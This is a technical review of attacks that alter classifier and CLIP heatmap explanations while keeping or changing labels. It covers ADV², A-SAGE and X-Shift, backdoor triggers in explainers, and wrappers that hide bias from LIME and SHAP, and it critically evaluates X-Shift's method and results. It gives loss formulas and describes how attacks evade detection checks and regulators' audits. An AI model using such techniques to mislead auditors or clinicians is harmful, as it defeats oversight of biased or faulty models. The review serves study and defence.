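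ADV² gives the clearest results for heatmaps. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, it produced the chosen wrong label 96% to 100% of the time, depending on the classifier and explainer. The heatmaps overlapped the originals by more than 0.5 on average for every explainer. For two explainers on ResNet-50, the overlap was 0.65 and 0.93, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 after ordinary PGD. PGD therefore changes many heatmaps enough to reveal the attack, and ADV² removes much of that evidence. The two attacks differed much less with simple gradient heatmaps.

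Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect the altered pictures by smoothing them slightly and checking whether the label changed. This caught about 97% of PGD pictures and 99% of ADV² pictures. When they adapted ADV² to evade the check, the check caught only 16.5% of the pictures for one explainer and 3.4% for another, and the heatmaps stayed about as close to the originals as before. A check that compares labels would probably fail to detect an attack that keeps the original label.

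Another experiment repeated the main test on photos of skin lesions, using a classifier that chooses among seven diseases. The average overlap exceeded 0.62 for all four explainers. This task may be especially easy for the attacker, because a heatmap centred on the lesion looks reasonable whichever disease the classifier names. For the same reason, the heatmap is a weak check on the diagnosis even without an attack.

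*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) reports the same problem outside images, in models that classify sequences of measurements such as heart recordings. It finds that an attacker can force a chosen label while keeping the explanation close to the original. This counts against the common assumption in auditing that a stable and plausible explanation implies a trustworthy decision.

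An attack meant only to change the label often changes the explanation too. *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (Zheng, Li and Liu, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference, describes A-SAGE, an attack on vision transformers designed to change both. It lowers the score of the correct label, spreads out the transformer's attention (the weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others) and shifts importance in the heatmap from the object to the background.

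With a budget of 16/255, perturbations computed on one transformer, CaiT-S, fooled the transformer ViT-B 79.4% of the time, six other transformers 81.5% to 92.0% of the time, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network, 49.7% of the time. These rates count only wrong labels. Most of the success comes from the classification loss. When the perturbations were computed on a different model, that loss alone succeeded 76.0% of the time on average over eight transformers, including the model used to compute them, and adding both explanation terms raised the average to 83.0%.

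Zheng and colleagues also claim that A-SAGE creates a coherent heatmap that appears to justify the wrong label. Their evidence for this is weak. They found that the old and new heatmaps had a cosine similarity of around zero, but a heatmap of random noise could also give that result. In one of their examples, ViT-B labels an espresso "eggnog" and the heatmap highlights the froth, which does look like a justification. In another, a different transformer mislabels the same picture and the heatmap shifts into the background.

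A-SAGE's loss uses the heatmap for the correct label and pushes importance towards the background. It doesn't reward a match between the heatmap and the wrong label, so any match would be a by-product. A-SAGE therefore shows that a perturbation can transfer well and also wreck the original heatmap on the surrogate, but not that an attacker can reliably forge a convincing explanation for the wrong label.

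### Attackers who change the model

All the attackers so far supply an altered picture. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's systematic review of attacks on explanations, separates these attackers from those who alter the model or the whole system around it. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) similarly distinguishes changing the data from changing the model.

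| Attacker | What they change | Which pictures it affects | What they have to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who supplies an image | The picture, by up to ε | That picture | Its appearance and, for an explanation attack, its label |
| The model's operator | The weights, or the program around the model | Potentially all of them | The model's overall accuracy |
| Someone who plants a trigger | The weights, during training | Any picture that contains the trigger | Normal behaviour on all other pictures |

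Only the first of these attackers uses an FGSM-style perturbation.

**Operators.** Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex, and a regulator who plans to check it for bias with an explainer. The developer keeps the bias but trains the model further with a penalty that hides it from the explainer. In their demonstration, the retrained model had essentially the same accuracy, but race and sex no longer appeared important. The regulator could not detect the manipulation without the original model or the training data.

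They did the same to three ImageNet classifiers, whose accuracy fell by only about 2%. The explanations for some of the manipulated models highlighted the edges of every picture, while others highlighted a fire engine as the reason for the label "Indian elephant". The pictures were unaltered, and the effect held across the whole validation set. A model trained to mislead one explainer also misled others. Checking a second explainer therefore protects less against an operator who manipulates the model than it seems to against an altered picture.

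A model's accuracy can stay steady even when its predictions change, and Noppel and Wressnegger formally distinguish between the two. If the original model is right on 76% of pictures and the manipulated one on 74%, they could disagree on up to half of all pictures, because they may make their mistakes on different ones.

An operator can also leave the biased model unchanged and build a wrapper around it. LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, give a model many artificially altered inputs and observe how its output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a wrapper that makes biased predictions on real data but yields innocuous explanations. In one test on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal records for predicting reoffending, even an extremely racist classifier got an innocent-looking explanation. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025)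 replicated the COMPAS experiment and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detect hidden bias substantially better than either method alone.

**Triggers.** A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) trained models for three of the four combinations in the table above, with a trigger that changes only the heatmap, only the label, or both.

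Which combination is useful depends on the task. For images, they consider it best to change the label and keep the heatmap, so that nothing looks unusual. In malware detection this would be pointless, because an analyst would see the contradiction if the model labeled a malicious app harmless while the explanation still highlighted its malicious code. They therefore trained an Android malware classifier to label such apps harmless and to produce explanations that highlight harmless features.

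### What an unchanged prediction means for an image-text model

For an ordinary classifier, an unchanged prediction usually means the same top label. A dual encoder such as CLIP produces an image vector and a similarity to each text, so "unchanged" can mean at least four things: the same top label, the same similarity to one text, the same ranking, or the same vector. Suppose a picture of a cat starts with the similarities in the first row, and CLIP uses its usual temperature of 0.01.

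| Picture | "cat" | "dog" | "horse" | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | – | – |
| A | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.24 | The top label | The order of the other two; "cat" falls from 99.7% to 73% |
| B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.20 | The similarity to "cat" | The top label is now "dog" |
| C | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 | The ranking and all the probabilities | Every similarity |

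Anyone using CLIP as a classifier would notice no change in picture C. In an image search for "cat", however, CLIP ranks it against other pictures, and a score of 0.18 would put it far down the list. An attacker can therefore change where a picture ranks in a search without changing how texts rank for that picture.

Keeping the full ranking of texts also keeps the top label, but keeping one similarity doesn't guarantee that either the ranking or the top label stays the same. Keeping the image vector exactly the same preserves the similarities, the ranking and the top label for every possible text. The heatmap can still change if it uses the vectors of separate patches.

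In practice the image vector always moves a little, but the label can't change unless it moves far enough. If the vectors for "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.9, they are 0.447 apart, so moving the image vector by a distance d changes the gap between the two similarities by at most 0.447d. The gap in the original picture is 0.06, so "dog" can't match "cat" unless d is at least 0.134, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.991 between the old and new image vectors. Any higher cosine guarantees that "cat" stays ahead of "dog", but the label might change if the cosine is lower.

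By this standard, some reported figures are weak evidence. Babadi and Karimipour devised X-Shift, an attack meant to move CLIP's heatmap while keeping its answer. In one of their ImageNet tests, they reported a cosine of 0.805 between the old and new image vectors, and a change of at most 0.004 in any label's probability. A change that small doesn't rule out a different label. When they ran FGSM and PGD on MSCOCO pictures for comparison, the label changed in every case, even though the largest change in probability was only 0.0014 to 0.0061.

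The probabilities were probably so close together because the calculation left out the temperature, as the paper's formula for preserving the prediction does. With 80 labels that all have a similarity of 0.20, each gets a probability of 1.25%. Raising one similarity to 0.30 puts that label clearly first but adds only 0.13 percentage points (0.0013) to its probability. The label can therefore change even when the probabilities barely do, so the most informative figure is the share of pictures that kept their label.

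### A chest X-ray with the right diagnosis

Babadi and Karimipour illustrate the danger with a hypothetical scenario. A system correctly diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, but an attacker alters the image so that the diagnosis stays the same while the heatmap highlights a clinically irrelevant region. The radiologist might then doubt the correct diagnosis or misread the evidence. Babadi and Karimipour did not test this scenario on clinicians.

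An X-ray usually goes from the scanner to the hospital's archive, then to the software that analyses it. An attacker would need access to one of these to alter the image, and would also have to know the model and the explainer. Patients have fewer opportunities to alter images, except when they bring them from elsewhere or upload photos of their own skin to an app. But anyone who can rewrite files in a hospital archive could also erase a shadow from a lung or swap two patients' images, which would mislead the radiologist even without a heatmap.

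Most attackers also seem to have little reason to leave the diagnosis intact. Someone who wanted to commit insurance fraud or harm a patient would usually gain more from a wrong diagnosis. Changing only the heatmap might suit a competitor who wants to make a good product look unreliable, or an attacker who wants to send a biopsy needle to the wrong place, and a correct diagnosis would attract less attention. But both plans work only if a doctor acts on the heatmap.

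Vadillo and colleagues list medical diagnosis among the tasks in which the explanation can matter more than the label, because it can guide treatment. Radiologists should notice if a heatmap for pneumonia highlights a collarbone, but they might find it harder to dismiss one that has moved from the pneumonia to an old scar in the same lung. Heatmap overlap doesn't measure how often they would be misled, since that depends on how much they rely on the heatmap after seeing the X-ray themselves.

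An attacker who plants a trigger in the model doesn't need access to the hospital's files. Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, trained a model that looks for 14 diseases in chest X-rays. Their trigger was a moiré pattern, the wavy lines that often appear when someone photographs a screen. They trained the model to produce normal heatmaps for clean X-rays but highlight an irrelevant region when the pattern is present, with little effect on its predictions. A doctor could activate the trigger accidentally by photographing a monitor to ask for a colleague's opinion. The attacker does have to persuade the hospital to use the model, and still needs a reason to want the wrong heatmap.

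Moving the heatmap without changing the diagnosis therefore looks like a poor plan for an attacker who can only alter an X-ray. The experiment is more useful as a test of the explanation. If an invisible change to the X-ray moves the heatmap without changing the diagnosis, a doctor shouldn't rely on the heatmap to explain the diagnosis, whether or not there is an attacker. Random noise and ordinary differences between scanners could cause similar problems.

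The threat is more serious when people use heatmaps as a security check. ADV² shows that a familiar heatmap does not prove the label is right, and in this setting the attacker has the usual motives for wanting a wrong label. The threat is also more serious when the reader has no expertise or another program uses the heatmap automatically, because a heatmap that makes no sense may go unnoticed.

Those responsible for a decision often have the clearest motive to keep it and change its explanation. For example, a lender that discriminates wants to keep refusing the same applicants while showing the regulator an innocent reason. Because the lender controls the model, it does not need to perturb an image.

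## Can an image-text model's heatmap be moved while its answer stays the same?

An attack on a classifier's gradient heatmap needs second derivatives. CLIP's usual heatmap, the patch-text similarity map, consists of similarity scores, so an attacker can change it with the same first derivatives that FGSM uses. Babadi and Karimipour used this idea to build X-Shift. X-Shift probably works to some extent, but it is hard to judge how well, because their paper contradicts itself in several places and leaves out comparisons that would show this.

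### How a patch-text map works

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each. It also computes a vector for a class token, an extra item that belongs to no patch. CLIP uses only the class token's final vector as the image vector. A patch-text map compares the patch vectors with the text instead:

$$s_p = z_p^{\top} t, \qquad p = 1, \dots, P.$$

Here $z_p$ is the vector of patch p, scaled to length 1, and t is the text vector. The program arranges the P similarities in a grid, enlarges the grid to the picture's size and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. For pictures 224 pixels square, *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives grids of 7 by 7 for the CLIP model ViT-B/32, 14 by 14 for ViT-B/16 and 16 by 16 for ViT-L/14.

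The rescaling hides how much the similarities differ. A map whose values run from 0.20 to 0.22 looks as vivid as one whose values run from 0.05 to 0.35. Changing each similarity by up to 0.02 could swap the high and low regions of the first map but would hardly affect the second.

The gradient of $s_p$ has the same form as that of any other similarity score. An attacker who wants to move importance from patch a to patch b can therefore take a single FGSM step:

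$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x (s_b - s_a)\big).$$

The attacker doesn't have to smooth any ReLU units first.

The attacker also has to keep the answer the same. To first order, holding all 512 entries of the image vector fixed puts 512 conditions on the perturbation, and choosing the change in each of ViT-B/32's 49 patch similarities adds 49 more. The attacker can adjust 150,528 colour values to meet these 561 conditions, so unless the conditions conflict, many perturbations will move the map as planned and leave the picture's similarity to every possible text unchanged. This count doesn't determine how large such a perturbation must be, so only experiments can show whether one fits within a limit such as 4/255.

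### The maps are often wrong before any attack

In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported that background patches tend to be more similar to an object's name than the patches that show the object. Their 2023 paper measures this with a contrast score, which is the average of the rescaled map inside a human-drawn outline of the object minus the average outside it. A perfect map would score 100%, and a negative score means the background is brighter. They tested five CLIP models on four datasets, and all 20 scores were negative, ranging from −9.9% to −27.9%.

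The table shows the three models that Babadi and Karimipour later attacked. "Modified" refers to CLIP Surgery, Li and colleagues' method for correcting the maps without further training.

| Model | ImageNet, original map | ImageNet, modified map | MSCOCO, original map | MSCOCO, modified map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | −21.9% | 36.7% | −21.0% | 31.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | −18.8% | 36.5% | −23.4% | 35.4% |
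| ViT-L/14 | −18.3% | 28.3% | −27.5% | 32.5% |

The 2022 paper also tests a crude correction, subtracting the map from 1 so that bright areas become dark. In the later paper's tests, this gives contrasts of 16.1% on ImageNet and 22.4% on MSCOCO for ViT-B/16. The original maps are therefore systematically reversed, not just noisy.

Li and colleagues first blamed the way CLIP pools patch vectors into one image vector. They trained new projection layers with different kinds of pooling, and only max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each channel, made the heatmap highlight the object. In 2023 they blamed self-attention, the step in which each patch draws information from the others. Patches in CLIP's last layers draw heavily on parts of the picture that show something else. They changed the last layer so that each patch draws mainly on patches similar to itself, and the contrast for ViT-B/16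 on the PASCAL Context dataset rose from −16.7% to 29.1%.

They also found that the map for an empty string looks much like the map for a real label. A good part of what a patch-text map shows therefore depends little on the text.

A human outline doesn't establish what the model used, since CLIP may well recognise a ship partly by the sea around it. But the full correction to the architecture, which runs alongside the original network and doesn't change its predictions, raises the contrast on PASCAL Context from −16.7% to 31.2%. The same answers can therefore come with nearly opposite heatmaps, depending on which vectors the program compares with the text.

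This matters for X-Shift because Babadi and Karimipour describe patch-text maps as faithful, and their example of a clean map highlights the right object, a bench. They may have picked good examples or processed the maps in a way they don't mention. They don't report how accurate their clean maps were. If a clean map already highlights the wall behind a bench, an attack that moves the highlight has not destroyed a good explanation.

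### Explanations that follow the score more closely

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, object that CLIP's score never uses the patches' final vectors. Their own map goes back one step, to the last attention layer, where the class token collects information from the patches. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution*, use the same construction and write the importance of patch i as

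$$A_i = \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}, \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}.$$

The number $v_{ic}$ is the value of patch i in channel c, and $\lambda_i$ measures how well the patch matches the class token's query. The vector o is the class token's output from that layer, so $w_c$ gives the effect of channel c on the similarity s. A patch scores highly if it matches the query well and its values raise s.

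Since $w_c$ is already a derivative, an attacker who differentiates the whole map needs second derivatives again. The attacker can reduce the computation by treating $w_c$ as constant and differentiating only $\lambda_i$ and $v_{ic}$. Both come from the forward pass, so first derivatives are enough, but the attack may be weaker because $w_c$ will also change.

A heatmap of either kind gives each patch one number, which can't show which word the patch matched. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, therefore also score pairs. They hide random sets of patches and words, record the similarity each time, and fit

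$$\hat s(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij},$$

where M is the set of patches and words left visible. The number $e_{ij}$ is what i and j add together beyond what each adds alone.

Suppose one patch raises the similarity by 0.10, but only when the word "dog" is visible, while another raises it by 0.05 regardless of the caption. If each item stays visible half the time, an ordinary heatmap gives both patches an importance of 0.05. The pair scores distinguish the two patches, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items. ViT-B/16 with a 30-token caption has 226 items and 25,425 pairs.

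In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) apply the idea to an existing explanation, Grad-ECLIP. They hide words and measure how the importance it assigns to each image patch changes. This separates the effect of "dog" on the heatmap from the joint effect of "black" and "dog".

Attacking the fitted pair scores would need only first derivatives, but it would need a gradient for every masked copy. In a least-squares fit, each coefficient is a weighted sum of the recorded similarities, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients. Keeping the answer the same also constrains this attack more than an attack on a patch-text map, whose entries don't have to add up to any particular value. With nothing hidden, the coefficients add up to roughly the similarity itself, so if one falls, others have to rise to keep the similarity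 the same.

| Explanation | Does the score use what it shows? | What an attacker has to differentiate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch-text map | Not the final patch vectors | Similarities, once |
| Grad-ECLIP | Yes | The score, twice, or the forward quantities once |
| Pair scores from masking | Yes, through masked copies | Similarities of many masked copies, once each |
| Metagame applied to Grad-ECLIP | Yes | As for Grad-ECLIP, for many masked copies |

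### The four losses in X-Shift

An X-Shift attacker chooses a target text that isn't the picture's label, such as "ground" for a photo of a bench. Babadi and Karimipour combine four losses:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{xai}} + \lambda_{\text{pred}}\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{patch}}\mathcal L_{\text{patch}} + \lambda_{\text{ent}}\mathcal L_{\text{ent}}.$$

**Patch similarity.** If $s_{i,t}$ is the similarity of patch i to the target text, the first loss is

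$$\mathcal L_{\text{xai}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{TopK}} s_{i,t} + \frac{\alpha}{P-K}\sum_{i \notin \text{TopK}} s_{i,t}.$$

The loss falls when the top K patches match "ground" better and the rest match it worse. The attacker chooses a text rather than an image region. If the top K patches are those already most similar to "ground", which is the natural reading, this loss mostly exaggerates the existing map for "ground". The paper also defines its overlap measure on the map for the target text. Someone checking why CLIP answered "bench" would look at the map for "bench", which this loss does not include.

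The second loss, the prediction loss, is the cross-entropy for the original label, computed from the class token. As printed, it has no temperature, which makes it a poor safeguard against a change of label. With two labels, its slope with respect to the similarity gap is 0.49 at a gap of 0.06 and only 0.50 at a gap of zero, where the label is about to change. With CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the slope would rise from 0.25 to 50, so the loss would resist the change much more strongly as the gap closed. Babadi and Karimipour also weight the patch similarity loss by 20 and multiply the weight of the prediction loss by 0.01.

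**Margin.** The third loss covers every patch and every other text c:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{patch}} = \frac1P \sum_{p=1}^{P} \max\Big(0,\ \max_{c \ne t}\,(s_{p,c} - s_{p,t} + m)\Big).$$

This loss is zero when every patch's similarity to the target text exceeds its similarity to each other text by at least m. It conflicts with the first loss, which lowers the target similarity outside the top K patches. Both losses can be small only if those remaining patches match the other texts even less than they match "ground".

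**Entropy.** The last loss is meant to make the map sharp:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ent}} = \sum_p m_p \log m_p, \qquad m_p = \frac{e^{s_{p,t}}}{\sum_q e^{s_{q,t}}}.$$

But this sum is smallest when all the $m_p$ are equal, so minimising it flattens the map. Minimising or maximising it also has very little effect, because the softmax again has no temperature. For 49 patches whose similarities have a standard deviation of 0.05, the entropy is about 3.9, only about 0.001 below its maximum.

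Another problem is that the printed algorithm's update, $x + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal L)$, raises the loss, although the paper presents the losses as quantities to minimise.

| Loss | Intended effect | If the attack lowers the loss | If the attack raises the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch similarity | Top patches match the target text | As intended | The opposite |
| Prediction | The label stays | As intended | The label is pushed away |
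| Margin | The target text wins at every patch | As intended | The opposite |
| Entropy | A sharp map | A flatter map | As intended |

Neither direction gives all four intended effects. The most likely explanation is that the code works and the write-up contains two sign errors, but readers can't reproduce the attack from the paper without guessing.

After each step, the algorithm keeps only the k largest pixel changes and undoes the rest. But after the first sign step, all the changes have the same size, so the choice of which k to keep is arbitrary. The algorithm also has no step that limits changes to ε, even though the paper later reports a budget of 4/255. The experiment with that budget used 400 steps of the Adam optimiser, which doesn't take plain sign steps.

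Babadi and Karimipour call the attack grey-box and say in the introduction that it needs no access to the model's parameters. But in their threat model the attacker has gradients, which in practice requires having the weights. "Grey-box" is defensible under NIST's definitions because the attacker doesn't know the training data. However, the attacker knows as much as an ordinary FGSM attacker, and many researchers would call the attack white-box.

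### How far X-Shift moved the maps

Babadi and Karimipour tested X-Shift on validation images from ImageNet, Flickr30K and MSCOCO. They don't say how many images they used or what k is in the top-k overlap. They describe the map as a 7-by-7 grid, which fits only ViT-B/32.

An overlap (IoU) of J means the two maps share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their top patches. The last column of the table gives this fraction, which is approximate because the overlaps appear to be averages.

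| Dataset | Model | Cosine of old and new image vectors | Top-k overlap | Top patches that stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 0.805 | 0.487 | 66% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 0.807 | 0.450 | 62% |
| ImageNet | ViT-L/14 | 0.948 | 0.551 | 71% |
| MSCOCO | ViT-B/16 | 0.977 | 0.611 | 76% |
| MSCOCO | ViT-B/32 | 0.953 | 0.556 | 71% |
| MSCOCO | ViT-L/14 | 0.962 | 0.583 | 74% |
| Flickr30K | ViT-B/16 | 0.935 | 0.841 | 91% |
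| Flickr30K | ViT-B/32 | 0.974 | 0.867 | 93% |
| Flickr30K | ViT-L/14 | 0.933 | 0.727 | 84% |

About a third of the top patches changed on ImageNet, and between one in fourteen and one in six changed on Flickr30K. If k were a quarter of all patches, two unrelated maps would have an overlap of about 0.14, so even the ImageNet maps kept most of their structure. The paper's conclusion that explanations can be "arbitrarily manipulated" is much stronger than these results support.

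We also can't tell how much of the change is due to the attack. Patches near the cut-off can enter or leave the top k after a tiny change in similarity, and the table has no comparison with random noise of the same size. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes alone reduced the overlap of gradient heatmaps to less than 30%. Patch-text maps may be steadier, but this table doesn't show whether they are.

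The transfer results have the same gap. The table shows the overlap when Babadi and Karimipour computed the perturbation on one model and measured the heatmap of another.

| Computed on | Map of ViT-L/14 | Map of ViT-B/16 | Map of ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Perturbations from ViT-B/32 changed ViT-B/16's maps almost as much as its own. The two models may share a weakness, or any disturbance of this kind might shift ViT-B/16's top patches. The other measures in the same test suggest modest changes. When the attack targeted the model it was computed on, the rank correlation between the old and new similarities was still 0.77 to 0.84.

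Babadi and Karimipour also tried other explanation methods on the altered pictures, including RISE, which masks random parts of the picture. They show example heatmaps but no measurements. They say these methods give diffuse maps for CLIP even on clean pictures.

### An ablation that contradicts its description

Babadi and Karimipour tested which losses matter by running the attack with all four, with the patch similarity loss alone, and with only the prediction and margin losses.

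| Losses used | Cosine of image vectors | Largest change in probability | Top-k overlap | Similarity to target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.977 | 0.000066 | 0.786 | 0.2406 |
| Patch similarity only | 0.988 | 0.000060 | 0.818 | 0.2405 |
| Prediction and margin only | 0.908 | 0.000540 | 0.724 | 0.2364 |

According to the text, the patch similarity loss alone moves the map most, and the prediction and margin losses barely move it. The table shows the reverse, since a lower overlap means a larger change. The text also says that removing the prediction loss raises the change in probability ninefold, from 0.000060 to 0.000540, but the larger figure is for the variant that kept the prediction loss.

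Swapping the last two rows would fix most of this, but the similarity to the target text would then contradict the description. Another possible explanation is that the program raised the loss, as the printed update does. The prediction loss would then push the picture away from its original label, and the variant that relied on it would disturb the image vector and the probabilities most, which matches the table. The margin loss may also have moved the map by itself, because it acts on every patch. We can't distinguish between these possibilities from the table. It also gives no target similarity for the clean pictures, so we don't know whether 0.2406 is an increase.

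### The comparison with FGSM and PGD

According to the paper's abstract, ordinary attacks fail to shift explanations in the same way, even with much larger budgets. The evidence is two cases from MSCOCO: an airplane picture on ViT-L/14 and a cat picture on ViT-B/32, both with "ground" as the target. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 128/255, while X-Shift had 4/255. PGD took 500 steps.

The table also gives each overlap as a number of shared patches, assuming k was 49 for ViT-L/14 and 9 for ViT-B/32. With those values, all ten overlaps correspond to whole numbers of patches.

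| Attack | Budget | ViT-L/14: overlap | Shared, of 49 | ViT-B/32: overlap | Shared, of 9 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, targeted | 128/255 | 0.181 | 15 | 0.385 | 5 | Changed |
| FGSM, untargeted | 128/255 | 0.195 | 16 | 0.059 | 1 | Changed |
| PGD, targeted | 128/255 | 0.153 | 13 | 0.125 | 2 | Changed |
| PGD, untargeted | 128/255 | 0.181 | 15 | 0.059 | 1 | Changed |
| X-Shift | 4/255 | 0.225 | 18 | 0.500 | 6 | Kept |

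The ordinary attacks all moved both maps further than X-Shift did, but they also changed the label every time, as they are designed to. The comparison therefore shows only that, in these two cases, X-Shift changed part of the map and kept the label with a small budget, and none of the other attacks did both.

A budget of 128/255 doesn't favour the ordinary attacks here, because a larger budget doesn't help an attack keep the label. It lets every colour value move by half its range, and people can hardly recognise the picture after changes that large either. The ordinary attacks also didn't need that much to change the label. On ImageNet, Wang, Zhang and colleagues reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0.0% with 50 steps at 4/255. We don't know how far FGSM or PGD would have moved the heatmaps at 4/255.

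The results also differed quite a bit between the two models. X-Shift left the cat's map much closer to the original than to a random one, since two random sets of 9 patches out of 49 share 1.7 on average. The airplane's map changed more, keeping 18 of its top 49 patches, compared with about 9 expected by chance.

We can learn little from the changes in probability, because X-Shift seems to have left out the temperature when computing them. The largest change in its two cases was 0.0003. If the list contained MSCOCO's 80 object names, the similarity changed by about 0.024, which would multiply a label's odds by about 11 at CLIP's usual temperature. The change of 0.004 reported for two of the ImageNet tests probably came from a list of fewer than 1,000 labels. With 1,000 labels and no temperature, each probability would be about 0.001, and adding 0.004 would require similarity to rise by about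 1.6, but CLIP's similarities don't vary nearly that much.

### What a fair test needs

First, X-Shift, FGSM and PGD should all run with the same budget, 4/255, on the same few hundred pictures or more. The most useful comparison would be with plain PGD that raises $s_b - s_a$ and discards any step that changes the label, because it would show whether X-Shift's extra losses achieve anything.

Every table should include results for random noise of the same size as the attack's changes. If random changes of 4 levels leave 90% of the top patches in place and X-Shift leaves 65%, the attack accounts for most of the change. If the noise leaves only 70% in place, the maps are unstable and the attack adds little.

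The label needs to be checked directly, by measuring the share of pictures that keep it and computing probabilities with CLIP's own temperature. Babadi and Karimipour report whether the label changed for the airplane and the cat, but not for the nine combinations of dataset and model. For those, they give only the cosine between image vectors and the largest change in unscaled probability.

The researchers should also measure the map for the predicted label, which is the one a user would see, and check its quality before the attack. Li and colleagues' contrast could be used to check quality for pictures with outlines. Testing a corrected map or Grad-ECLIP alongside the original would show whether the attack affects explanations that work reasonably well, or mainly ones that already often highlighted the background.

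### Other attacks that shift a model's focus

Three other papers show that small perturbations can redirect what an image-text model highlights, but in each case at least part of the answer changes too.

Co-Attack's heatmaps come from ALBEF on visual grounding, which means finding the part of a picture that a phrase describes. Zhang and colleagues drew them with Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's features by the gradient of the score. They show a single example, with a budget of 2/255 and one replaced word. Changing only the picture or only the phrase hardly moved the heatmap. Changing both independently moved it slightly, and coordinating the two changes moved it away from the object.

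For this task, the heatmap can't move far without affecting the answer, because the answer depends on how ALBEF's Grad-CAM heatmap ranks the candidate regions supplied by an object detector. The result shows that an attack on the joint vector also changes the heatmap, even though it didn't target the heatmap.

When Feng and colleagues used PGD to change CLIP's label, importance shifted across the words of the text as well as across the picture, even though they had altered only the picture. They show this shift in one figure but don't measure its size.

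The formula for a similarity's gradient explains why the words are affected. With the roles of picture and text exchanged, the gradient with respect to the text vector before normalisation, w, is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial w} = \frac{\hat u - s\,t}{\|w\|},$$

where $\hat u$ is the image vector and t is w at length 1. The text encoder does exactly what it did before, but the gradient contains $\hat u$. Any attack that moves the image vector therefore changes the weights that the explanation gives to the text's channels. Feng and colleagues themselves suggest that the disruption travels through these gradients. An attacker who kept the image vector fixed while moving a patch-text map would leave this gradient unchanged.

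The third paper aims at a place in the picture, which X-Shift's losses don't do. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, want to protect privacy by hiding a chosen region from models that write text about pictures. Their attack lowers

$$\sum_{l,h}\Big(\sum_{i}\sum_{j \in R} A^{(l,h)}_{ij} + \lambda \sum_{j \in R} \|V^{(l,h)}_j\|\Big),$$

where R is the set of patches in the region, $A_{ij}$ is how much patch i draws on patch j in layer l and attention head h, and $V_j$ is the information that patch j offers. All of these come from the forward pass, so first derivatives are enough, and the published pseudocode takes sign steps.

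They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which each model had correctly detected the object in the region. The table shows how often the model still classified the object as present in the picture after the attack.

| Model | Attention term only | Information term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.0% | 58.3% | 1.7% |
| Instruct-BLIP | 28.6% | 10.6% | 10.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 14.1% | 10.7% | 6.1% |

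These perturbations had no size limit, and some are visible in plain areas such as sky. With a limit of 20/255, Instruct-BLIP still detected 39.6% of the objects and BLIP-2 30.8%. In the paper's example, an attention map shifts clearly away from the hidden region.

VIP therefore moves the model's focus away from a region the attacker chose, but does so to change the answer about that region. These regions covered about 62% of the picture on average, so descriptions of the whole picture changed as well.

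The middle column of the table shows that, on Instruct-BLIP, removing the information from the region worked as well alone as it did with the attention term. This is a reason to be cautious about attention maps, which may look much the same whether or not any information is left in the region.

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues also found that the attack worked poorly when they included too many layers. With the first 24 layers of BLIP-2's image encoder, detection fell to 6.1%, but with 32 it fell only to 65.4%. Up to about layer 24, each patch's vector draws mainly on itself and its neighbours. After that the pattern disappears, and the researchers suspect a vector no longer describes its own part of the picture. If the same is true of CLIP's last layers, a patch-text map can place information at one spot that the encoder gathered from another, even without an attacker.

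## What protects similarity scores and heatmaps?

Developers can protect CLIP's similarity scores by training the image encoder further on adversarial images, or by processing each image before CLIP classifies it, which leaves the encoder unchanged. Most defences for heatmaps come from work on classifiers, and some don't suit a patch-text map.

### Three losses for robust fine-tuning

Robust fine-tuning applies adversarial training to an encoder that already works. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on attacked zero-shot classification:

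$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log\frac{e^{s(x_i+\delta,\,t_{y_i})/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(x_i+\delta,\,t_k)/\tau}}.$$

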